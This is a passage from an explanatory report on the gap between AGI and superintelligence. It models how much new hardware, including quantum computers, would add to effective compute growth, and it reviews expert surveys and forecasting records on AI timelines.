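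Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability stops rising when compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become, so a software explosion on existing chips would be impossible. Experiments also take a lot of compute. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

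Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could become rapidly better at optimising algorithms, programming and mathematics while its other abilities improved at the old pace. This would be the specialist route without its last step, since the narrow system would keep getting better at research without producing a general one. They add that a narrow system might discover a method, such as efficient continual learning, that spreads the gains to other abilities.

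### What new hardware would add

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors, which are 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

That makes it possible to express the value of a new device in time. If a device makes a share $f$ of the work free, the whole runs $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. At tenfold growth a year, the gain is worth

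$$365 \times \log_{10}\frac{1}{1-f} \ \text{days}$$

| Share of the work made free | Speed-up of the whole | Worth this much ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 17 days |
| 50% | 2 times | 110 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 100 times | 2 years |

A quantum computer that took over a tenth of the work of AI development at no cost would therefore bring every later milestone forward by about two and a half weeks. This assumption is generous, because no known quantum algorithm does a tenth of the work of training a language model. The gain would also come only once, and companies could easily lose more time redesigning their software for the new machine.

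The same device saves more time if ordinary growth slows, so new hardware matters most if the other sources of growth run out. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute would still grow at least fourfold a year without rising investment. At a fourfold rate, halving the work would save about six months instead of 110 days.

Suppose instead that a technology raised the yearly growth in computing power per dollar from 1.5-fold to twofold. Effective compute would then grow 13.3-fold a year instead of tenfold, saving about 46 days for each year the faster growth lasted. After about two and a half years, the total time saved would exceed the one-off saving from halving the work. After ten years, there would be 18 times as much effective compute as without the technology, equal to 15 months of ordinary growth.

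Quantum computers could most plausibly raise the growth rate indirectly, by simulating materials accurately enough to help engineers find better transistors, memory or cooling. If that raised the yearly gain in computing power per dollar from 1.5 to 1.6, it would save about ten days a year. The improvement would also take a long time to begin, because after the simulation somebody has to make the material, test it and build it into a factory process. In Forethought's terms, this would strengthen the chip-technology loop, which is already one of the slow ones.

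Cheaper computing shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence only if that gap is time spent waiting for compute. The effect could be larger if a shortage of compute for experiments were keeping $p$ just below 1. Easing that shortage might then turn fading growth into accelerating growth, although a larger supply of ordinary chips would do the same.

### What surveys have asked

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked directly about the gap between AGI and superintelligence in a survey in 2012 and 2013. They contacted 549 people in four groups: participants at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. In all, 170 people replied. Müller and Bostrom described a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most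 professions within two years and within thirty years of its arrival.

The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The most-cited researchers were more doubtful, at 5% and 50%. These respondents expected a much longer gap than in the recent growth models, but they answered before modern language models existed, and probably few of them had studied the feedback in detail.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. People could choose several from a list that did not include quantum computing. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and computational neuroscience with 42% each. Artificial neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, got 40%, faster hardware 37% and whole brain emulation 29%. Support for emulation ranged from 46% among attendees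 of AGI conferences to zero among the most-cited researchers.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the explosion argument, which says that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The full survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and a random subset answered this question. Just over half of them thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right, and just under a third called it likely or quite likely. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, so it doesn't cover whether that will happen. In the group's 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within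 thirty years.

Small changes in a question's wording lead to large differences in forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but for machines fully automating every occupation it was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year difference probably reflects how people answer such questions more than what will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and members of the public. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI had to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the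 median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are for the arrival of AGI and don't cover the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on the time between "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of tests including a Turing test and a video game, and a superintelligent system that answers questions. This interval is longer than one that starts from expert-level AGI, because weakly general AI is an easier milestone to reach. Metaculus also has separate questions on when each kind of AI will arrive, but subtracting one median date from the other doesn't give the median gap, because the forecasters who expect AGI early may also expect a short gap.

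None of these surveys seems to have included a question on whether quantum computing would contribute to AGI or superintelligence. Metaculus has questions on quantum computers, such as when one will factor large numbers, but they are separate from its questions on AI. So there is no good measure of how many experts take the quantum route seriously.

Past forecasts have erred in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. More recent errors have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert put the chance that the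 growth of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Fifteen months later, METR's range for Anthropic already included a threefold speed-up, though in benchmark progress rather than effective compute.

These results concern particular abilities or the speed of research. By most definitions AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score a forecast of how long superintelligence will take to follow it.
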